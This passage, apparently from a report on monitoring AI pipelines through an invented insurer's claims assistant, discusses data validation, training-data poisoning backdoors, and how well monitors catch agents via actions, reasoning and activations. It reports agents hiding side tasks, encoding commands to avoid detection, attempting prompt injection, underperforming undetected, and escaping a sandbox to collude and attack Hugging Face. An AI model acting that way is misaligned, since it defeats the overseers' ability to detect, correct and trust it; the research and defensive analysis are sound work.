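Scoring only the letters would give 86% and wouldn't show what to repair. The table shows that the search was incomplete for 18 of the 28 wrong letters. In the other ten, the model had the right clauses and misused them, so a better search wouldn't help. The 12 correct letters in the second row are cases of masking, in which the search failed but the missing clause didn't matter or the model guessed correctly.

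The insurer should also measure how much irrelevant text the search returns. If it returns the two clauses needed along with six others, it has found everything, but three quarters of the clauses the model reads are irrelevant.

These scores depend on the experts' markings, which go out of date when the policy changes. If the insurer keeps last year's markings, the search will score well for returning last year's clauses. Live claims have no markings, so the insurer can measure search quality only on the test set and on cases that experts review later. For other claims, it can track cruder signals, such as how many searches return nothing or return a clause outside its validity dates.

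### Requests with known answers

The serving infrastructure can fail even when the data, the search and the model all work. An operator can test it by sending the live system a request with a known answer and comparing the result. The insurer might submit the same fictitious claim every ten minutes, with payment going to a test account, and check that the letter states the right sum and cites the right clause. The check should compare only the sum and the clause, because a language model may word the letter differently each time.

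Test requests can expose a server that runs the wrong model version or cuts off long documents, but only if they reach that server. Anthropic's misrouting bug initially affected 0.8% of requests for one model. If each test request has an independent 0.8% chance of hitting a fault, an operator needs to send 373 requests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. An operator who can address servers individually does better by sending a request to each one.

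A simple fictitious claim may reach the faulty server without revealing the fault, because a degraded system may still settle it correctly. The fictitious claims should therefore include long invoices and policies with many exclusions. They must also take the same route as customers' claims, because a separate test environment may not have the fault.

### A changed query and a missing year of data

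For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in Europe who had turned machine-learning prototypes into working systems. One described a team that deliberately didn't tell the operations staff about its development decisions, to save time on coordination. Someone then changed a database query in the data pipeline. The pipeline kept running, but errors in the data gradually made the model less accurate and affected business decisions. The participant said the change could have caused damage "close to millions of euros", and the company later introduced automated alerts for such discrepancies.

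This is one person's recollection of a loss that might have happened, and Shome and colleagues don't describe what the query changed. Comparing the query's results before and after the change would be the obvious safeguard. Leest and colleagues heard a more detailed account of a similar error, in which a team discovered after a few months that one of its filters had been excluding a quarter of its data. Counting rows before and after the filter would have revealed the error on the first day.

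*We're Not Just Monitoring Input Data. We're Monitoring What the Models Output* (Harjani, August 2026) is a first-hand account from Nirvana, an insurer whose software sets most prices without human review. A partition, which is a section of a large table, failed in an upstream data source. More than a year of historical risk data went missing from the period that Nirvana's systems processed, and no alert went off. A diagram in the article shows the failure leading to incorrectly priced premiums. A freshness check on the newest records could have passed, but a count of the days with data would have shown the gap.

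Nirvana repaired the fault and added several levels of validation to every external data source, but then concluded that these checks still missed a category of failures. Its models write risk scores into tables, which the pricing software reads when a customer asks for a quote. The scores can be wrong even if every input is valid. For example, a scoring run might skip a group of customers or use an old copy of the data, and still report success.

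Nirvana therefore checks the tables of scores as well. It tests whether the scores lie in a valid range, whether enough customers received one, and whether the distribution has shifted from its usual shape. It also compares scores from consecutive days for customers whose data haven't changed. If one of these scores moves by more than a set tolerance, something other than the customer has changed, perhaps the model version or the copy of the data.

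Harjani lists three problems that these checks caught and input validation would have missed, but gives no false alarm rate. The article calls this output monitoring, although the tables lie between the model and the final price. The equivalent for the claims assistant would be checking the proposed decision before the payment goes out. Both halves of Nirvana's experience thus support checks inside the pipeline. Harjani acknowledges that these checks can't catch a plausible but wrong score for one customer, which Nirvana can detect only by comparing the score with what later happens.

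### Faults that enter in training

The effects of a data fault can outlast its repair if a model is trained on the faulty data. Shankar and colleagues, who built a validation system at Meta, illustrate this with a new version of an app in which the sound doesn't work. The app sends wrong audio data, and an automatic process retrains the model on them. The test data come from the same period and contain the same fault, so the new model passes. Once engineers repair the sound, the model performs badly again because it has adapted to an app without audio. The validation system therefore has to find the fault before retraining begins.

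Attackers may also tamper with training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned (manipulated) documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it produce gibberish in response to the trigger.

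The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the backdoor's success.

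Without the trigger, the fine-tuned models behaved normally and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data. An output check has nothing to flag until somebody uses the trigger, and drift tests on live data don't help either.

The study tested only simple behaviours, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. It left open whether such backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly answers that question. Its backdoors, which affect what an AI agent does, survived three kinds of clean follow-up training. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model. So the two results together don't show that 250 documents could create a lasting backdoor in an agent.

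*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters would have to find nearly every poisoned document. They would also need an extremely low false alarm rate. Souly and colleagues' largest training sets contained 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A filter that found all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 260,000 false alarms, more than 1,000 for each poisoned document.

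Inspecting the content may fail altogether if the problem isn't visible in any document. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

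Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the size of the addition and on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. At the most favourable size, this rose to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% when the test used no system prompt.

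According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and co-authors traced the effect to the few positions in the data where teacher and student would have predicted different tokens, and found that it disappeared when training ignored those positions. Several models, including Llama 3.1, showed no effect.

These results make subliminal learning a less likely cause of trouble in any given system, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Its method isn't public, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test their own explanation there. Commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA, so an insurer that fine-tunes a model on letters written by another model may be using it.

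Provenance records can help in both situations. They show where each piece of training data came from, when it arrived and which person, program or model produced it. A list of numbers from a cat-loving teacher looks like any other, but its record can identify the teacher. If the insurer later learns that one version of its assistant had a fault, it can find and exclude every training example that version wrote, without having to recognise the fault in any of them. If a supplier turns out to be compromised, the insurer can do the same with everything the supplier delivered.

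A record of where data came from doesn't prove that the data are harmless. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so even a reputable source can contain poisoned pages. An insurer that rents its model also has no record of the original training data and can document only the data it adds.

### False alarms

The main objection to upstream checks is that data change constantly for harmless reasons. Shankar and colleagues describe an early system at Meta that alerted engineers when a feature (one of the model's inputs) lost more than 30% of its completeness. Some models used tens of thousands of features, a few of which were almost always broken, and most of these breakages barely affected the predictions. So the engineers silenced the alerts. Some improved the alerts by adjusting the thresholds by hand, but this took so much work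 that they eventually abandoned the method.

More recently, teams in two of the seven sessions that Leest and colleagues held said that broad monitoring produced many false positives. If a team has no measurements further down the pipeline, it can't tell whether a change upstream matters. Adding checks also makes false alarms more frequent. If the insurer runs 40 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, it will get at least one on about 33% of days.

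Singh measured false alarms in a 30-day simulation. Five drift tests compared random samples from a public dataset of about 30,000 people with the full dataset, so there was no drift and every alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm for two of the tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Cases per day | PSI, threshold 0.2 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, 5% level |
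|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PSI does so badly on small samples because it counts chance variation as drift. With 50 cases in ten equal bands, each band should hold five. If one holds two and another holds nine, which easily happens by chance, those two bands alone contribute 0.10, half the threshold. The insurer's 500 long invoices a day are enough for a reliable test, but a rare type of claim with 50 cases a day would probably cause constant false alarms. Splitting the data into groups therefore makes faults easier to see only if the groups are large enough.

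The simulation used one dataset, and its figures for the other test look too good. A single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 of 30 days by chance, and testing 14 features should produce more. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold, corrected for the number of features, substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are the same with and without it. The finding about PSI and small samples is more convincing because it follows from how the index works. A low false alarm rate isn't sufficient, because one of the five tests rarely raised an alarm but also missed nearly all the drift Singh deliberately introduced.

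Meta's remedy, a system called GATE, groups features that normally change together. It calculates how unusual each group looks and compares the result with earlier days when nothing went wrong. A broken logging program that affects 50 related features therefore doesn't cause 50 separate alerts. In tests on two Instagram pipelines, GATE's precision, the share of alerts that point to a real failure, was 2.9 times that of an earlier method in the first pipeline and 1.3 times in the second, an average of 2.1. These factors are rough because each test covered only about a month and, under the strictest definition of failure, the first pipeline had only about five days with one.

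Other remedies set thresholds from past data. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) presents a method that generates rules from a pipeline's own history, and tests it on 2,000 columns of Microsoft data over 60 consecutive runs. The test counted alarms on untouched data as false and altered other data to see whether the rules would flag the changes. Nirvana now uses an AI agent to draft new checks. The agent proposes thresholds based on the observed distribution and tries each check on real data before an engineer reviews it.

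One team in Leest and colleagues' study acts only when several signals change together, for example when more values are missing from a feature and the model's predictions also shift. The team reports that its alerts are much less noisy, but the rule filters out any fault that leaves the predictions unchanged, and these masked faults are a main reason for checking upstream. GATE has a similar limitation because Meta tuned it to find data faults that reduce a model's performance.

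A team can keep the weaker signals without having each one interrupt someone. One practitioner in Shome and colleagues' study stops the pipeline when data fail a critical test, so that wrong figures never reach a report. Nirvana likewise distinguishes between checks that block the pipeline and checks that only log a warning. But Shankar and colleagues point out that if Meta stops retraining too often, its models become outdated. The insurer could hold back any claim whose line items don't add up, since this delays only one customer, and collect drift warnings for an engineer to review once a week.

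## Checking an agent's actions, reasoning and internal activity

An agent can have correct data and healthy servers and still use them improperly. So far, the claims assistant has followed a fixed order of stages. Suppose the insurer instead lets the model look up customer records, request missing documents and issue payments in whatever order it chooses, so that one claim may take 30 steps. The insurer wants a second language model to monitor these steps and must decide what that monitor can read.

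### What each kind of evidence adds

| Evidence | What it might show for one invented claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | The letter and the payment both state €1,200 | How the assistant arrived at the sum |
| Tool calls and responses | The assistant opened another customer's record | Why it did so |
| Chain of thought | The model planned to skip a failing identity check | Anything the model did without writing about it |
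| Full transcript | The model planned one thing and did another | Effects outside the session |
| Activations | The model's internal state resembles earlier runs in which it hid something | A reason that a person can read |
| Records outside the transcript | The bank made two transfers, but the transcript mentions one | The model's reasoning |

The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Sometimes only this text shows whether a wrong action was a mistake or deliberate. For example, the assistant would make the same tool call to open the wrong customer's record whether it had mistyped a number or was looking for a receipt to copy.

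Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To build an activation probe, an engineer collects runs with and without a certain behaviour, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total exceeds a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, and it may detect something the model never wrote down. But a flag comes with no explanation, and the probe may fail on behaviour unlike its training examples. An insurer that rents its model usually can't build a probe, because it has no access to the activations. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of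 a system in which other models also read the agents' reasoning and actions.

Network logs, payment records and file histories come from other systems, so they don't depend on what the model reports about itself. A network log can show that an agent contacted an outside server even if the transcript is incomplete, but not whether the task required the connection.

### Actions, reasoning or both

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, compared three of these views. One monitor read only actions, which here included tool calls, the tools' responses and the final answer. Another read only the chain of thought, and a third read everything. Most tests used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor.

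Such a comparison needs cases in which the researchers know what happened. In some, the agent gets an impossible coding task, so it must have cheated if its code passes the task's tests. Others use maths and physics problems for which experts have listed the valid routes to the answer, and the monitor must find evidence of one of them. In the rest, the researchers change one thing in the prompt, for example by adding a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D, and the monitor must say whether the change influenced the agent.

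The researchers scored the monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of real cases flagged × share of innocent cases passed

A monitor that tosses a coin has a g-mean² of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything has a g-mean² of 1 × 0 = 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its g-mean² is zero. The score also doesn't change merely because one model cheats more often than another, so researchers can use it to compare models.

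The tests with hints need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the hinted answer in 25% of runs without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers, so a monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers gets a full score for catching influenced ones. This standard is lenient because the model in the example actually follows the hint in 80% of runs and reaches the same answer by chance in another 5%. A monitor could therefore miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a full score.

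Monitors given only the agent's actions had middling scores. Those given only the chain of thought did significantly better, even without the tool calls or the final answer, and those given everything generally did best. Among the agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception because it was relatively easy to monitor from its actions and had the least informative chain of thought of the models tested. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

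*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse with actions alone than with the reasoning or the whole exchange. Looped models run text through the same layers several times before producing the next token. In some examples, extra passes led to final answers with shorter explanations or none, so an action-only monitor had less to read. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the effect, which didn't occur consistently.

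In January 2026, METR published figures on how much an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. In its evaluation, an agent receives a main task, which the monitor knows about, and a side task to complete without being noticed. The six main tasks include finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election and completing a machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks would take a person between about ten seconds and two hours, and range from copying a line of text into a file to installing software with a known security flaw. The monitor reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the agent was doing anything besides its main task. METR sets the threshold so that each monitor flags 5% of the runs in which the agent did only the main task.

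The table shows the share of successful side tasks that monitors caught, averaged over the monitors.

| Agent | Reasoning hidden | Reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78%, from summaries of the reasoning |

Monitors missed 48% of GPT-5's side tasks without access to its reasoning and 20% with access. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught most of its side tasks without them. The two rows don't show which agent is easier to monitor, since they cover different sets of runs.

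These figures are corrections from July 2026; METR had originally reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5, rather than 28. The corrected figures are still uncertain because, even with 120 innocent runs, the threshold depends on about six of them. METR also hadn't trained or carefully prompted the agents to hide their side tasks, and many behaved very suspiciously, so monitors would probably catch fewer agents that were good at concealment. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a busy system. With 10,000 correctly handled claims a day, it would produce 500 false alarms.

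Many of the misses had little to do with what the monitor could see. In one run, GPT-4o noticed that the agent had downloaded a tool for finding security weaknesses but decided that this could be part of the main task. More evidence of the download wouldn't have helped, so the insurer would have to give its monitor clearer rules about which actions a claim can justify. When GPT-5 was the monitor, however, it mostly failed on runs in which the agent worked out the side task in hidden reasoning, which the monitor couldn't see, and then wrote only a short answer to a file.

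### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting, reads everything an agent saw and did, including its tool calls and chain of thought. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

The monitor found agents that had encoded commands to avoid detection, called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. Others tried prompt injection, inserting instructions into text in the hope that another AI system would follow them. OpenAI said its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to reach a user's goal, but that it had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

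In at least one case, the full context changed how an agent's messages could be interpreted. The agent had written messages telling its user to delete security keys, which look like an attack on their own. The transcript showed that the agent had first received hundreds of identical requests for the time, apparently from an automated program. OpenAI considered extreme confusion a more likely explanation than a serious attempt at prompt injection. Some readers disagreed and thought the agent was trying to stop the requests. A monitor given only the last message would have missed the requests that led to it.

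A monitor from the same model family as the agent could share the agent's weaknesses, or even cooperate with it. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and runs several monitors on each transcript, including older models. OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case employees had reported independently, along with others. This is a modest test, because employees report only what they notice, and an agent that hides something from them may hide it from the monitor too.

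### When a longer record helps

Showing a monitor more text can worsen its performance if the transcript becomes too long for it to process. In its evaluation, METR recorded such transcripts as having a suspicion score of zero. This happened in 23% of runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the monitor and 8.7% with DeepSeek R1, but in less than 4% with any other monitor. Most of these transcripts included the agent's reasoning, which made them longer, so the extra evidence hurt the weaker monitors. When METR looked only at runs that every monitor could process, seeing the reasoning helped all of them.

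Monitors can also miss things in a transcript that fits in their context window. GPT-4o failed to notice an agent solving a combinatorics puzzle halfway through a machine-learning task. METR saw this kind of mistake more often when the main task was longer.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly monitors notice a coding agent's first harmful step. It tests monitors on 108 runs in which the agent does something harmful, such as sending out private data or deleting a database, and 108 in which it completes the same kind of task properly. The monitor sees each proposed step before the agent carries it out, but can't see later steps.

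Two monitors with the same evidence can perform very differently, depending on how they analyze it. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 95.4% of the harmful runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. A set of 847 text-matching rules caught 86.1% of the harmful runs but flagged 77.8% of the clean ones. In the runs the language model caught, 89% of its flags came at the first harmful step or within the next three steps. For the rules, the figure was 23%, about what random timing would produce, because most of their flags came before anything had gone wrong.

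In a further test, a monitor given only the previous five steps flagged 59% of cases early, compared with 55% for one given every previous step. Old, irrelevant steps may slightly hinder early detection. But the difference is small, and both figures are well below the 89% in the main test, so this is weak evidence for hiding earlier steps. The runs are also all model-generated and tidier than real logs.

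Guan and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) tested a modified version of the model Kimi-K2.6 on a main task and a covert side task. Among the runs in which the model completed the side task, longer runs were also generally easier to monitor. When the model was not told to hide the side task, monitorability came close to its maximum of 1.0 in longer runs. Telling the model to hide it reduced monitorability, especially in shorter runs.

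These results are compatible if the effect of length depends on what the extra text contains. A longer chain of thought about a suspicious payment gives the monitor more chances to find an explanation for it. Two hundred routine lookups before the payment add text to read but no evidence about the payment. An agent that must hide a side task over many steps also has more chances to reveal it, but this helps only if the monitor can still find the revealing step.

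The insurer could divide long transcripts into pieces, as METR planned to do. But if one piece shows the assistant reading a forged receipt at step 3 and another shows it paying at step 28, neither may look wrong on its own. Each piece would need a short record of earlier decisions and the documents behind them. Extra text can also mislead a monitor. Guan and colleagues report a few cases during OpenAI's own training runs in which the agent's final response, apparently aimed at the model that scores answers in training, also fooled the monitors.

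### The limits of reasoning text

A chain of thought helps a monitor only if it contains the relevant reasoning in a form the monitor can understand. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model may reason in illegible or encoded text, or not write its reasoning down at all. A model may also plan a safe answer and then give a harmful one, which is a reason to check its actions as well.

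A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even if it omits some of what the model computes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, the degree to which the text reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A model doing long multiplication might never write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the calculation. For the insurer, the text needs to show why the assistant made a payment, but it can leave out many smaller steps.

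Some misconduct requires very little reasoning, though. When the OpenAI researchers gave agents broken tools or withheld essential information, they found cases in which the monitor had no evidence to work with. The agent only had to claim that it had finished the job, which takes no planning. The claims assistant could likewise write that it had confirmed a customer's identity without considering whether to lie. The tool calls would show whether it had run the check.

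A model can also take a visible action that its reasoning doesn't mention. In one test, the modified Kimi-K2.6 was supposed to sort emails and secretly set up automatic deletion. It set up the deletion through a tool call, but its reasoning dealt only with the sorting. The original model discussed the deletion openly in its reasoning. The researchers had trained the modified model to control the persona in its reasoning, but not to evade monitors.

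Training can give a model a stronger incentive to hide its plans. Suppose a developer lowers the model's score whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. If the penalty depends only on the text, both work equally well, so the developer may lose the evidence of cheating without stopping it.

Guan and colleagues tested this pressure directly on models the size of o4-mini. In one training run, they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter, and monitorability fell significantly. Monitorability kept falling after the length stabilised, as some of the reasoning shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". In another run, they penalised a model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws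 in a scoring rule). Monitorability didn't fall overall and dropped slightly in only one of 13 evaluations.

The second result may be reassuring, because narrow pressure didn't teach the model to hide its reasoning in general. It could also mean such damage is easy to miss, since 12 of the 13 evaluations didn't reveal it. The researchers suspect the effect was small because the topics rarely came up in training. They ran only a few experiments and make no strong claims.

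*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* says that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, so that the text remains informative. Indirect pressure remains, because length penalties can favour compressed reasoning and training on final answers can affect the reasoning that precedes them.

So far, ordinary training has had mixed but mostly mild effects on monitorability. In two large OpenAI training runs, average monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable drop midway through the run for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. These changes mostly followed changes in the length of the reasoning. One apparent decline, in a test of deliberate underperformance, was a measurement error. The model had largely stopped underperforming, so the score reflected random variation instead of hidden intentions. Guan and colleagues later changed their method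 to omit results in such cases.

Evidence from March 2026 also suggested that models would have difficulty disguising their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which models are given instructions for their chain of thought, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Across more than 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10%. The models were much better at following such instructions in their final answers. Telling them that they were being monitored raised the success rate by at most four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk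 to monitoring at the time.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, stated that the new model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, says that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths, even with full context.

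OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. It also says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

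That last figure is difficult to interpret on its own. Fewer flags may mean the model misbehaves less, but a less monitorable model would also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Checks that don't depend on the chain of thought, such as comparing the files before and after a task, would help distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI says the results show why auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought are important.

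### Patterns across runs, steps and agents

Some failures can't be detected from any single transcript. Suppose the claims assistant prints another customer's phone number in a letter. If the two customers' numbers have the same format, a monitor that reads only this letter can't detect the error. It would need the correct number or a second run for comparison.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well a monitor can do with one transcript. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty runs flagged and the share of clean runs passed:

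balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of clean and faulty runs differ. It is 0 if clean and faulty runs produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript. In the example with the phone numbers, TV is 0, so even a perfect monitor can't do better than a coin toss, or 50%. If the leak puts a blood type where an address should be, TV is 1, and a monitor can in principle catch every case.

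Xu tested nine language models as monitors on artificial exchanges in which a user asks for a piece of personal information. When the leaked information was obviously of the wrong type, the models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program that checked for valid values scored 100%. In a separate comparison, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so they had not been making full use of the evidence they were given.

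When the leaked value looked just like the right one, asking the monitors to imagine a second run with different data for the other customer left them at 50.4%. They reached 90.0% with a real second run and a rule for comparing the two runs. The insurer could copy this method by changing the other customers' records in a test environment, running the claim again, and checking that the facts in the letter stay the same.

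The wording may still vary, so the insurer also has to decide how much of the response to compare. In Xu's tests, comparing only the requested piece of information caught 99.7% of leaks in that piece but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. These percentages come from one researcher's simple artificial cases and may not apply to real letters. The upper limit applies more generally because it follows from the mathematics.

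A harmful pattern may also develop over several tasks. Xu cites a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread across several changes to a program. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that read more of the history. Used with other monitors, it reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

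The clearest example with many agents is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into its systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent's transcript might have included some of these messages but couldn't have shown how many agents took part. Network records could have shown connections to Hugging Face but not their purpose. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

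The attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face, the company attacked, disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This suggests that the recording contained enough evidence for an early warning. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test, and a replay can't show how quickly staff would have understood the alert and stopped the agents.

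A September incident is better evidence of the system's speed, because the system was monitoring live. When a model in training reached the public internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. The incident involved only one model, so it is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect coordination among hundreds.

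The insurer could face a smaller version of the same problem even if its agents don't cooperate. Suppose 40 sessions of the claims assistant each approve a plausible claim from a different customer, and all 40 payments go to the same bank account. A monitor that reviews each transcript separately may find nothing wrong. Grouping the payment records by account would reveal the pattern, even though those records contain none of the assistant's reasoning.

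## Choosing where to place the checks

The insurer could put a check at almost every stage of the claims assistant, but each one costs money. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that in agentic workflows, a single verifier (an extra step that judges a model's output) can multiply the cost of a task by up to 53.2 and its running time by up to 28.9. Checking every step adds cost and running time at each one, while checking only the final step misses chances to correct errors early.

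The insurer can list the failures it knows about, with the expected daily loss from each, and the possible checkpoints, with the daily cost of each. It then estimates how often each check would catch each failure, and adds checks one at a time as long as the next one prevents more loss than it costs.

### One check: every case or none

Factories have a long-established rule for how much to inspect at a single check. In *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming considered how many purchased parts a company should inspect on arrival. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes his all-or-none rule, which holds that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none.

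Inspecting a part costs a fixed amount. Skipping the inspection costs, on average, the share of parts that are defective multiplied by the cost of repairing a finished product with a defective part in it. The company has to replace a defective part either way, so the price of the replacement cancels out. Inspection therefore pays if:

share of defective parts > cost of one inspection ÷ cost of one repair

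In one of Deming's examples, a television maker pays $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a defective one, so testing saves money only if more than 1% of circuits are defective. Only 0.015% are, yet the company tests them all and wastes almost 30 cents on each, or nearly $18 per 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store pays $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. Checking saves money if more than 0.05% of transactions contain a mistake, and 0.1% do, so the store should check every one.

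The rule assumes that the company is dealing with a single type of part, has replacements available and tests every finished product. It also assumes that a defective part always makes the product fail this final test and a good part never does. An AI pipeline violates the last two assumptions, because masking hides some faults and no final test catches all the others. The insurer can adapt the rule by replacing the repair cost with the average loss from a fault, and by including the detection rate, the share of faults the check catches. Checking every case then pays if:

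fault rate × detection rate × loss per fault > cost per check

It is still all or none. If the insurer checks a share *q* of its cases, the average cost per case is:

fault rate × loss per fault + *q* × (cost per check − fault rate × detection rate × loss per fault)

The expression in brackets doesn't depend on *q*. If it is negative, each additional check saves money and *q* should be 1. If it is positive, *q* should be 0.

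In the invented example, intake misreads 200 of 10,000 invoices a day, or 2%. Suppose each misread invoice costs the insurer $2 on average, and validating an invoice costs 0.4 cents and catches 90% of misreadings. Each validation then prevents 0.02 × 0.9 × $2 = 3.6 cents of loss on average, nine times its cost.

The cost per check has to include the work that flags create. The 0.4-cent figure applies only if software rereads flagged invoices at almost no expense. If a clerk had to spend 50 cents' worth of time on each flag, the 180 correct flags a day would cost $90. A false alarm rate of 1% would add 98 flags and bring the total cost, including validation, to $179 a day, well below the $360 of prevented losses. At 5%, the total would be $375, which is more than the check would save.

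*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for detecting faulty citations, reports that checking a citation with a language model costs about 100 times as much as checking it with rules. The language model is worth the extra cost mainly where faulty citations are common, or where people review the flagged citations and filter out false alarms.

Deming's rule also depends on a stable fault rate. SPC for Excel warns that even a company that has chosen "no inspection" must inspect enough parts to know that its supplier's process hasn't changed. The insurer likewise needs spot checks, because a software update could raise the rate of misread invoices overnight. The warning these checks give may make them worthwhile even if they cost more than the faults they catch would have.

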